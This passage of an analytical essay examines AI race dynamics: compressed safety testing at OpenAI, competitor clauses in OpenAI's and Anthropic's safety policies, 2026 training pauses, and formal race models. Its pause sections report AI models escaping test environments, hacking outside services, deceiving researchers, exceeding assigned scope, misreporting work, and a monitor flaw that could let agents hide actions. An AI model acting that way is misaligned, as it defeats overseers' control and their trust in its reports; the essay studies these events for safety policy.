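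Once Christiano understood how broadly Habryka was defining investment, he was willing to accept the $10 billion figure. It increased investment by only 2% to 5%, which he guessed could bring artificial general intelligence forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Overall, he guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought it forward by one to four weeks.

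Habryka guessed eight to 16 weeks. He thought the extra money would do three to five times as much to shorten timelines as other AI investment, because more of it would go directly toward general AI. He also thought it possible that ChatGPT had made the race much worse. When UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in January 2023, he raised his estimate of its impact by half.

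Another commenter doubted that the total could be so high. If four technology companies each invested $50 billion, and spent two dollars on equipment for every dollar of salary, each would have to hire about 55,000 people at $300,000 a year. The companies employed only 100,000 to 200,000 people each. The commenter guessed that the four would invest about $50 billion in total. $10 billion would be a much larger share of that smaller total, but Habryka had justified the $10 billion partly by the size of the total, so that estimate should probably shrink too.

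Both men made clear that all of these numbers are guesses. Later reporting on ChatGPT's origin allows a rough check. If OpenAI would otherwise have launched its assistant with GPT-4, ChatGPT came about 15 weeks early. For Christiano's range to be right, between about 7% and 27% of that head start must have carried over into later progress. For Habryka's lower figure, a little over half must have. His upper figure, 16 weeks, is slightly more than the whole head start, so it could be right only if ChatGPT also sped up later progress in some lasting way.

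Christiano's range seems more plausible on this evidence. OpenAI was recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, so ChatGPT's reception can't have led to that model. GPT-4 would have impressed investors in March 2023 even if nobody had heard of ChatGPT, perhaps even more, because the change would have been more sudden.

Habryka was more worried about two effects that this calculation leaves out, both of which are hard to express in weeks. He thought ChatGPT would bring more companies into the race, and that regulation would be harder once Google and Microsoft were both committed. A commenter replied that large companies sometimes welcome rules that hurt smaller competitors.

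### What data would settle it

The most useful evidence would be a laboratory's internal plans for launch dates, staff, chips and testing time, dated before it learned of a rival's demonstration.

Software projects often run late, and a rival's launch may make one less late, so checking whether a model came out before its planned date would miss some of the acceleration. Suppose a laboratory normally launches its models four weeks behind schedule, but only one week behind after a competitor surprises it. The surprise has saved about three weeks. To measure this, researchers would need launch plans from quiet periods as well as from periods after a rival's launch.

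They would also need records of the projects that lost staff and chips. OpenAI's code red looks like pure acceleration if they examine only ChatGPT, but it also delayed work on agents, advertising and Sora.

Demonstrations with a fixed date would be especially helpful for answering this question. AI companies don't choose when the International Mathematical Olympiad takes place each July, so a laboratory that announces a good score that month hasn't timed the contest to answer a rival. If its competitors moved researchers to mathematics soon afterward, and their earlier plans showed no sign of such a move, the result would be a likely reason. However, rivals know the contest date in advance, so they might change their plans before it.

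Companies rarely publish this kind of information, but some of it may come out anyway. A former OpenAI executive has already described private talks with Anthropic in a deposition, and a lawsuit could reveal dated launch plans. Anthropic and OpenAI both filed confidentially in June 2026 to go public, though a prospectus is more likely to contain spending figures than old launch schedules. Laboratories could also give dated plans to an outside auditor, who could keep them from rivals and later compare them with what happened.

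## Do labs cut safety work when a rival's release puts pressure on them?

Labs do sometimes shorten safety testing to meet a launch date. People who worked on OpenAI's testing described this to reporters in 2024 and again in 2025. It is much harder to show that a rival's release was the reason. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training while competitors kept launching, which would be unexpected if labs were simply racing each other.

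### Sooner, less tested and less safe

An early launch doesn't necessarily mean that a lab tested the model too little, or that the model was less safe as a result, though critics of a rushed launch often treat these three claims as one. Any of them can be true without the others. A lab can launch early by dropping a marketing campaign and leave the testing unchanged. It can also launch on the planned date but test less, because training finished late and the lab didn't want to delay the launch.

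Showing that a lab launched early requires a plan with a later launch date. Showing that it tested less requires knowing how long it spent testing comparable models and how much it got done in that time, since a day of automated tests may cover more than a week of manual testing does. Showing that a model was less safe is hardest. The best evidence would be a harmful flaw that appeared after launch and that the missing tests would have caught.

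If testers have a 10% chance of finding a particular flaw on each working day, they have about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of finding it within five days. The chance rises to 88% within 20 days, which the EU's code of practice treats as the minimum for most evaluations, and to almost 99% within 40 days. Cutting testing from 40 days to 20 therefore reduces the chance of finding the flaw far less than cutting it from 20 days to five.

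Extra days of testing don't help if none of the tests can reveal the flaw. Anthropic was in roughly this position in 2026. After its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, it wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present", meaning that the auditing had missed how far the models would depart from what their developers wanted. Anthropic has since added tests aimed at that behavior.

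### GPT-4o's week of testing

OpenAI announced GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference began. GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for checking whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. In July, The Washington Post reported that testers had compressed these checks into one week despite complaints from employees.

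The Post had three sources for the pressure on the safety team, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date and, before testing began, invited staff to a launch party. One source said, "We basically failed at the process." A representative of the preparedness team also confirmed to the Post, in milder terms, that the timing had been "squeezed" and said the team was "rethinking our whole way of doing it" (Washington Examiner, *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*). OpenAI's spokesman acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for the safety team but said the company "didn't cut corners" (Windows Central, *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*). These accounts are compatible, since a tired team can still complete a full list of tests in a week.

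GPT-4o also received testing outside that week. OpenAI's *GPT-4o system card* describes more than 100 outside testers who worked on successive versions from early March to late June. They had been testing for about ten weeks when GPT-4o launched, and they continued for more than a month afterward. Some of that later testing still preceded the release of the new voice feature, which OpenAI held back until the summer.

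The employees who complained had expected GPT-4o to pass, so the episode is good evidence that testing was shortened but almost none that the model was less safe. The precedent is more worrying, because acting on a bad result becomes very awkward when leaders have already set the release date and sent out the party invitations.

Google's part in this is uncertain. OpenAI seems to have chosen a date one day before Google's conference to draw attention away from it. Companies announce such conferences months ahead, so OpenAI could have been hurrying to beat Google's demonstration. But the timing alone doesn't show why OpenAI's leaders picked the date, and they might have set an equally tight deadline for some other reason.

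### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety tests from months to days. Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that testing had become less thorough, with fewer resources for reducing the risks it found (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and one current tester called the change "reckless" (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*). OpenAI released o3 five days after the story came out.

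Eight sources are a lot for a story like this, and their accounts fit what employees had said about GPT-4o. However, the comparison with GPT-4 favors the story's claim, because GPT-4 was a large jump over anything OpenAI had sold before. Many later models were modest updates, which may not need six months of testing. The outside testing times disclosed for later launches also vary a lot, with no steady decline.

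OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 15, 2025) that reasoning methods let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it was building automated tests that could keep up, alongside slower "deep dives" by experts. This is a sensible reason for testing each model faster. It also implies that the release schedule now determines how long the tests can take, which is roughly what the testers were complaining about.

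A lab's own safety policy can cause rushed testing, even without pressure from a rival. Anthropic's original policy required new evaluations every three months. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished the latest round three days late, and it extended the interval to six months "to avoid lower-quality, rushed elicitation". Elicitation means getting a model to show everything it can do, and a tester who does it badly will underestimate the danger.

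### How competition entered the written rules

In its April 2025 update, OpenAI also wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It set four conditions: it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

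The reasoning seems to be that a safeguard does less good once people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. If a competitor's model will explain how to make a pathogen, a refusal from ChatGPT mostly sends the user to that model. This holds only if would-be attackers know about the other model and can easily use it, so the safeguards on a widely used model still do some good when the weakly protected one has few users.

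The rule also creates a problem if several companies adopt it. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 10 and most labs were at 8, one lab's release of a dangerous model at 3 would let every other lab drop to 4 and still truthfully claim to be more protective than the worst. Each could also argue that its change added little to a risk that already existed. OpenAI's third condition is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met.

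The sentence drew criticism at the time, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute (Fortune, 2025). *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an independent reading, makes the more general criticism that the framework "isn’t much of a commitment" because OpenAI hadn't stated how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked. That omission leaves OpenAI so much freedom that it hardly needs an exception for rivals.

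Anthropic made a larger change to its safety policy on February 24, 2026. Earlier versions committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations unilaterally.

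An appendix lists the promises that depend on competitors. Two of them involve delay, and both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the speed of AI progress:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that nobody else is close, it will delay as needed to make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk. This lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
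- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until it matches them.

Neither promise covers the case people worry about most, in which a competitor is both close to Anthropic and careless. Anthropic still promises some protections in that case, but not a delay.

If a rival publicly demonstrated a highly capable model, Anthropic could no longer believe it was the only lab with one, and its first promise, to wait, would lapse. Secrecy might weaken the promise just as much, though, because Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence of what its competitors can't do.

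Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem. If one developer stopped while others went ahead with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their influence and their ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME, according to Semafor, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The argument depends on Anthropic being more careful than whoever would overtake it, which may be true, but any lab can say the same about itself.

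Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It rewrote the rule in anticipation of a launch, rather than in response to a particular one. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and the July 2026 version still contains the appendix.

### The pauses of 2026

Both companies paused within months. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model that it says had no part in the break-in.

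On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the models the company was preparing for release. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. The company restarted a large reinforcement-learning run on August 28, according to *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities*. OpenAI wrote that the new security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had never before paused development over safety.

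Anthropic disclosed its own pause two weeks later. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported on September 1 that the company had stopped higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks and had since resumed most of it. Anthropic had also suspended outside cybersecurity tests of those models because the tests had let Claude reach other people's computers.

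OpenAI stopped again around September 20, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. This pause covered training and internal use of its frontier models and lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had its own agents try to escape, and some did, through previously unknown software flaws. It fixed the flaws they found and resumed on October 1.

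At the end of September, OpenAI also canceled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI described the problem more mildly, saying the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done.

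Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5.1 that same month, so OpenAI must have known its main competitor was still advancing. The two OpenAI pauses lasted 25 days in total, about half of the seven weeks that a leading model typically stays on top of Epoch AI's index. A delay that long is some evidence against the view that competition prevents OpenAI from slowing down.

But the sacrifice was limited, because work on customer products continued through the August pause. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with stronger protections against misuse on September 3, 27 days after announcing that the model might be critically dangerous. It launched two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, in the last full week of September, during the second pause. Stopping training for 11 days has little effect on that month's products, because the company has already trained them.

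OpenAI didn't stay slow for long, either. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The scrapped model, GPT-6.1, had been due in October, so Astra came out 17 to 47 days after that planned release. The new model may well be safer, but outsiders had little evidence to judge by in late October. At that time, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research described several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

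### Why the companies could afford to stop

The simplest explanation is that the danger now threatened the companies themselves. Formal models of races often predict that close competitors will skimp on safety, and that prediction is most plausible when the harm is distant and falls mainly on other people. But in the summer of 2026, both companies' models were breaking into other organizations' computers during tests, and another break-in could have brought lawsuits, lost customers and new laws. By August 10, members of Congress were promoting an "AI Kill Switch Act", according to a news item on Rep. Lieu's website.

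OpenAI's framework probably helped too. It requires adequate safeguards during development, as well as before release, once a model reaches the Critical level, which Forlini describes as a commitment to pause. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and its finding about Astra gave it a separate reason to act. People inside a company who want to slow down can use a rule written in a calmer year, even if outsiders can't enforce it.

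The companies don't seem to have needed a deal to pause. Nolan (2026) called Anthropic the second leading lab to reveal a pause, and by then it had been holding back training for weeks. Neither had publicly made its pause conditional on the other's. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did call for tools to coordinate pacing "across labs and across countries", where pacing means holding capability growth to a rate that safety work can match. It is much easier for two companies to stop for a few weeks after a scare than for either to stop for a year.

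Holding back GPT-6.1 may have been an easier decision for OpenAI than it looks. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did, so OpenAI had a commercial reason not to release it. A model that worked well for customers but also helped attackers would be a better test of whether a lab will withhold a model for safety reasons.

### Rivals' releases or ordinary haste?

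Any company with investors and bills wants to launch soon, and would sometimes rush its testing even if its competitors released nothing. This ordinary haste should shorten testing at nearly every launch, while pressure from a particular rival's release should shorten it mainly in the weeks after that release.

By that standard, the Financial Times report looks more like ordinary haste. It described a gradual decline from months to days, with no single launch as the trigger. City AM wrote that the cuts came "as OpenAI races to stay ahead" of Google, Meta and xAI, but it did not show that the race caused them. GPT-4o is more suggestive because of Google's conference, but the motive is undocumented. OpenAI employees reportedly asked for more time with GPT-5.2 right after Gemini 3 came out, though only secondhand accounts support this. Bard remains the strongest example because, within weeks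 of ChatGPT's release, the head of Google's AI governance tied a lower standard to the pace of releases.

Competition in general almost certainly shortens testing. A lab with no rivals would lose little by waiting another month, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have now written into their rules that competitors' actions can change their obligations to the public. Outsiders mostly can't separate the effect of any one demonstration from the effect of competition in general. OpenAI's clause might eventually help, because the company has promised to announce any change it makes to its safeguards under that clause. Outsiders would then have a dated statement linking the change to a rival's release.

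## What do formal models say about rivals who can see each other's progress?

In formal models, letting rivals see each other's progress can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on what they see and what they already knew. A modeler can change what the rivals know while holding the rest of the race constant, which nobody can do with real labs, but the modeled race has to be very simple.

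### A race in which precautions cost speed

Bostrom's warning about visible capabilities rests on a model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c + (1 − s). The team with the highest score wins and builds the AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level.

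A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e = 0, the team doesn't mind who wins safely. If e = 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The follower can accept defeat, in which case the leader wins safely with probability s and the follower expects (1 − e)s. Or it can overtake the leader by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, in which case it expects almost s − Δ. Overtaking is worthwhile if

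s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader therefore loses the race if it takes more precautions than Δ/e allows. It has no reason to take fewer, since it is already winning, so its safety level is

s = min(1, Δ/e).

With e = 0.8, a lead of 0.4 gives s = 0.5 and a 50% risk of disaster. A lead of 0.1 gives s = 0.125 and a risk of 87.5%. The risk is zero only if the lead is at least 0.8.

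The follower loses in both examples but still affects the leader's safety. When the lead is 0.4, the follower's safety is only 0.1, which leaves it just behind the leader. If the leader chose even slightly more safety, the follower would win.

If skipping all precautions saves six months, as in Bostrom's example, and the leader is seven weeks ahead, the typical lead on Epoch AI's index, then Δ is about 0.27. With e = 0.8, the leader can take about a third of the precautions it would take without competition. The corresponding risk of disaster is 66%, but this is not a forecast, because the model assumes that an AI built with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster.

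### Does knowing more make the race more dangerous?

Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In the second, each team knows only its own. In the third, every team knows the capability of all the teams. Each team's capability is random and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ. When µ is high, differences in capability tend to be large compared with what a team can gain by cutting corners.

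Their formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams with e = 0.8:

| µ | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% | 63.0% | 58.7% |
| 2 | 0% | 27.0% | 34.7% |
| 3 | 0% | 12.0% | 24.3% |

In every row, the outcome is safest when teams know nothing. Such a team expects to win half the time. If it cuts its safety by a small amount ε, it raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the half of cases it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The two effects balance when s = µ/(2e). With µ = 1, s = 0.625. With µ = 2, a cut so rarely changes the winner that both teams choose complete safety.

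When teams can see each other's progress, some pairs discover that they are close and cut corners. With µ = 2, nothing can offset this, because teams that discover they are far apart would have been completely safe even without that information.

A team that knows only its own capability instead sets s = c/(1 + e). With e = 0.8, a team with a capability of 0.9 chooses s = 0.5 and a team with a capability of 0.2 chooses about 0.11, so weaker teams take more risk. The winner is weak only if both teams are, and the probability of that falls in proportion to 1/µ² as µ rises. The probability that the teams are close in capability falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/µ. This is why full information is the most dangerous condition in the lower two rows but not in the first.

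In the model, a public demonstration can lower or raise the risk, so the summary of *Racing to the Precipice* is too simple when it states that danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities and their own. A lab has usually tested its own models, so a rival's demonstration mostly moves it from knowing only its own capability (the middle column) to knowing its rival's too (the right-hand column). This lowers the average risk by about four percentage points when µ = 1 and raises it by about eight when µ = 2.

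The column for complete ignorance is still relevant. Armstrong and colleagues argued in 2013 that AI researchers were close to that condition, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be. When a rival proves that something is feasible, a lab in that position also learns something about its own capability.

Under full information, adding teams raises the risk because the top two of five teams are usually closer in capability than two teams competing alone. With µ = 2 and e = 0.8, the risk rises from 34.7% with two teams to 60.3% with five, which is discouraging because the industry has at least five serious competitors.

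### Learning that a rival is far away

The smallest advantage decides the race in *Racing to the Precipice*. A team that is ahead by a hair wins for certain, so a team that is behind by a hair has a very strong reason to cut corners. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Their competitors are two states. Each has a performance k, equal to its capability minus its safety level, and state 1 wins with probability

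e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)).

Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718…, not enmity. The number m measures how strongly relative performance determines the winner. If m is 0, each state wins half the time whatever it does. If state 1's performance is 0.1 higher than state 2's, state 1 wins 62% of the time when m = 5 and 99% of the time when m = 50. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one.

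Information about rivals' capabilities has two opposing effects on safety. States that discover they are close cut their precautions, but states that discover they are far apart compete less, because the follower gains little from a desperate effort and the leader has little fear of being overtaken. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the second effect is larger unless the race is highly decisive, so in most races public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge.

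An earlier draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), explains why luck matters so much. When luck plays a larger part, cutting corners on safety gives less of an advantage, so everyone has reason to be more careful. This effect is strong among competitors who can see that they are far apart. Those who can't see each other's progress don't know that one of them has almost no chance of winning, so they keep taking risks in case the race is close.

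For one set of values (µ = 1.44, enmity of 0.9), the draft finds that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only if m is above about 6. Emery and colleagues call such values extreme, which seems too strong. At m = 6, a rival with a performance advantage of 0.1 wins only 65% of the time, and one with an advantage of 0.5 wins 95%. A real race could easily be that decisive. But the harm done by public knowledge needn't be large. With the same µ and enmity and no role for luck, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give nearly the same risk, about 49.5%, for private and public knowledge.

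Whether it helps for rivals to see each other's progress therefore depends mainly on how much their capabilities differ, how much they could gain by cutting corners, and how reliably a small advantage wins. It is hard to say where AI labs fall on these factors. Their short leads suggest that the best labs are close in capability, in which case visibility could be harmful. But the lead also changes hands often, so a small advantage today may not decide who wins, which is a reason to think visibility could help.

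A demonstration may also change how decisive the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be decisive if the path to the technology is clear, for example because it improves on an existing one, and undecisive if researchers are still searching through many ideas. By that reasoning, o1 could have made the race more decisive by showing that longer reasoning was worth pursuing. The model doesn't include this effect because it treats decisiveness, m, as fixed.

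Two further results suggest that a large lead doesn't always make a race safer. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe study when a state uses a risky technology before learning to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, a follower holds back unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report an earlier finding by the same three researchers that a wider gap makes the race riskier when hostility is high. A follower that can't bear to lose may gamble because it is far behind.

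When Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that the losers can also cause a disaster, the race becomes more dangerous, partly because each state relies on the other's precautions and neglects its own. This assumption fits AI better than one in which only the winner's system is dangerous. The break-ins of 2026 involved models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, so at least one of the companies involved was not in the lead.

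### Seeing that a rival has stopped

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He said, "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses this exchange to introduce a model in which each firm wants to stop only if its rival does.

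In one model, two firms develop a technology at the same speed, and each chooses when to stop for good. Each firm's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's. As long as either firm is still developing, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, that risk disappears and they keep earning money from what they have built.

Suppose further development would raise a firm's profits at rate α and the disaster arrives at rate λ. Continuing alone is worthwhile only while α is greater than λ. As development continues, α usually falls and λ rises, so at some point continuing alone stops being worthwhile. If firms see each other's decisions immediately, they never go past that point. A firm can safely stop there first because it knows its rival will see this, have no reason to continue alone, and stop too.

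If a rival takes time to notice that a firm has stopped, the firm loses ground in the meantime, and the disaster could still happen. In one of the paper's examples, α = 0.5, λ = 1, a rival's progress reduces profits at a rate β of 0.25, and firms discount future profits at a rate r of 0.1. If the unit of time is a year, each firm's future profits are worth 10 times its current annual profit if both stop now, 1.18 times if both race until disaster, and 0.74 times if the firm stops and its rival never does.

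Racing forever becomes a possible equilibrium (a set of choices that neither firm would change on its own) if the news arrives at a rate below

rα / (λ − α + β) = 0.05 / 0.75 = 1/15.

That corresponds to an average delay of more than 15 years. In this example, firms that trust each other's judgment gain so much by stopping that they don't need very prompt news.

Fudenberg and Koh next take up the harder problem of trust by supposing that a rival may be of a type that never stops, whatever it sees. A firm can then stop on an agreed date and hope that its rival does the same, or keep going past that date until it has proof that its rival has stopped. With no agreed date, it can stop first and wait for its rival to follow.

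This table shows what each choice is worth, in multiples of current annual profit, if a firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. Racing forever against a rival that also races is worth 1.18.

| Average delay of the news | Stop on the agreed date | Wait for proof | Stop first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 years | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 |
| 6 months | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 |

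When the news takes 3.3 years to arrive, waiting for proof that the rival has stopped is slightly worse for a firm than stopping on time, so the firms can keep an agreement to stop together. When it takes one year, waiting is better, so both firms would wait and neither would get the proof. Neither gains by stopping first, since its payoff would be 1.07 instead of 1.18, and the firms race until disaster. Faster news makes the outcome worse because a firm loses less by checking on its rival before stopping.

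When the news takes six months to arrive, stopping first becomes slightly better than racing, and two firms that are both willing to stop are no longer certain to race forever. But the improvement may be small, because the paper's formula guarantees only that the chance of their racing forever is at most about 90%. Even if the news were instant, that upper limit would be about 30%.

In this example, more transparency does harm only if a firm thinks there is about a 7% to 12% chance that its rival would stop. A firm that thinks the chance is higher can benefit from faster news without first passing through the dangerous range. If it puts the chance at 50%, an average delay of a year is enough to keep the probability of endless racing below 2%. These figures assume an extremely dangerous technology, with a 63% chance of disaster in the first year, so the exact range means little. But they suggest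 that Amodei's concern about enforcement matters most when rivals distrust each other deeply.

Real labs can also resume after stopping, whereas stopping is permanent in *Racing to Ruin*. The 2026 pauses lasted days or weeks. Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms could resume, threats to do so might prolong the race. The same threats might also help firms stop earlier, because each would know that if it broke an agreement to stop, its rival would resume too.

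### Progress behind closed doors

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same two economists, lets firms slow down and speed up again. Each firm chooses a development speed between 0 and 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g. A disaster can end both firms' profits, but only when the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle. Pacing means developing at speed g and staying out of danger.

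With a constant danger λ above the safe level, there are three possibilities:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), firms that start at the safe level can't sustain pacing, because each does better by racing whatever its rival does.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both pacing and racing can be equilibria. Each firm prefers that both pace, but will race if it expects its rival to race.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, racing isn't worthwhile even against a rival that always races, and only pacing survives.

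The 1 − g term is how much faster a racing firm advances than a pacing one. If both firms race, the extra speed raises each one's profits at rate α − β, because each gains from its own progress and loses from its rival's. If only one races, the extra speed raises its profits at the full rate α. Faster safety research makes a given model safer and also lowers both cutoffs, which makes pacing easier to sustain.

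A delay between internal progress and release matters in the middle range. Suppose a rival sees only a firm's released models, each of which comes out after a delay L. A firm that secretly starts racing can then race for a time L before its rival notices. By then it has built a lead of L(1 − g), which it keeps even if the rival immediately starts racing too.

Take α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5, a discount rate of 3 and a danger λ of 0.9, which lies between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. Pacing is worth 0.400 to each firm, and open racing is worth 0.345. The paper's formula for the value of secretly racing simplifies to

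0.417 − 0.072e^(−2.4L).

If the delay is 0.25, secret racing is worth 0.377 and both firms prefer to keep pacing. If the delay is 1, secret racing is worth 0.410 and pacing breaks down. Secret racing and pacing are worth the same at a delay of about 0.61, by which time the cheater has built a lead of about 0.30. The time units are arbitrary, so 0.61 doesn't correspond to any particular number of months.

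Prompt public releases would shorten the delay. So would an outside evaluator stationed in each lab to tell the others whether that lab was keeping to the agreed pace, a role the paper suggests for groups such as METR. An evaluator could do this without showing customers, investors or rival researchers what the new models can do.

In this model, transparency doesn't guarantee pacing. Both firms racing remains a possible equilibrium however quickly they see each other's progress, so pacing also requires each firm to expect the other to cooperate. If the danger is low enough, they won't pace even with full transparency.

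Another weakness of this version is its assumption that hidden models cause no danger until their developer releases them. If unreleased systems can cause a disaster, as the Hugging Face break-in suggests, a firm that races in secret exposes itself to that danger sooner, which might discourage it from racing. The firm also exposes a rival that is still pacing and does not know the danger has risen.

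### What a demonstration lets rivals see

These models address different questions, so they conflict less than they seem to. Armstrong and Emery-Xu and their colleagues ask what happens when rivals learn each other's capability. The effect can go either way, because rivals may learn that they are close or that they are far apart. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms learn whether a rival has stopped, and in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, they learn whether it has secretly sped up. Both kinds of information help firms keep an agreement, except in the narrow case where they have so little trust that each insists on proof before acting.

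A public demonstration mostly shows rivals the minimum that a lab can do, and it is poor evidence of whether the lab is still training. A competitor that judged only by launches would have missed OpenAI's September 2026 pause, during which the company launched two models.

A demonstration therefore tends to give rivals the kind of information whose effect is most doubtful, and little of the kind that supports restraint. A company can also share information that supports restraint without showing a new capability, as OpenAI did when it announced its August 2026 pause, though rivals had to rely on the company's word and heard only after the pause had started.

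In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), labs slow down if they all publish their capability findings immediately. No lab can get ahead by going faster, since its rivals would have the same findings at once. Each lab's research also moves every lab forward, so each lab has to account for the full danger of its own research. In the paper's main scenario, three competing labs go from automating AI engineering to surpassing the best human experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common speed limit chosen for their joint benefit, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%.

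Gan took the 18 months and the 75% as assumptions from another group's scenario, so the calculation can't confirm them. Gan also models far more complete openness than labs practice, and acknowledges that real releases come late, that labs keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can read what labs publish. Bostrom's argument that openness increases the number of close competitors is probably a better guide to partial openness, where a lab can still withhold enough to get ahead.

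### What the models leave out

Most importantly, these models leave out the possibility that a demonstration shows a rival that a method works. In *Racing to the Precipice* and the model with luck, a team's capability is fixed before the race begins. In Fudenberg and Koh's two papers, each firm already knows how to advance at full speed and learns nothing technical from its competitor.

In the example with e = 0.8, suppose the leader's capability is 1.0 and the follower's is 0.6, and both teams know this. The leader's safety is 0.5. The leader then demonstrates a result, and the follower drops its unsuccessful projects, copies the approach and reaches 0.9. The lead shrinks from 0.4 to 0.1, and the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 87.5%. Neither team was ever mistaken about the other's capability, so all of the added danger comes from what the follower learned about the technology.

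Song and Zhao's model includes learning whether a problem is solvable, but not the possibility of a disaster. In a model with both, a demonstration would help the follower progress faster but might also discourage it by showing how far ahead the leader is. The net effect would probably depend on how much of the method the demonstration reveals, which differed greatly between o1 and R1.

Neither *Racing to the Precipice* nor Emery-Xu and colleagues' model represents how long the race takes. Teams choose their precautions once, and one team wins. These models can therefore show how visibility affects safety, but not how much sooner a capability arrives. A demonstration that led every lab to finish its next AI system a month sooner, with the same precautions, would have no effect in either model.

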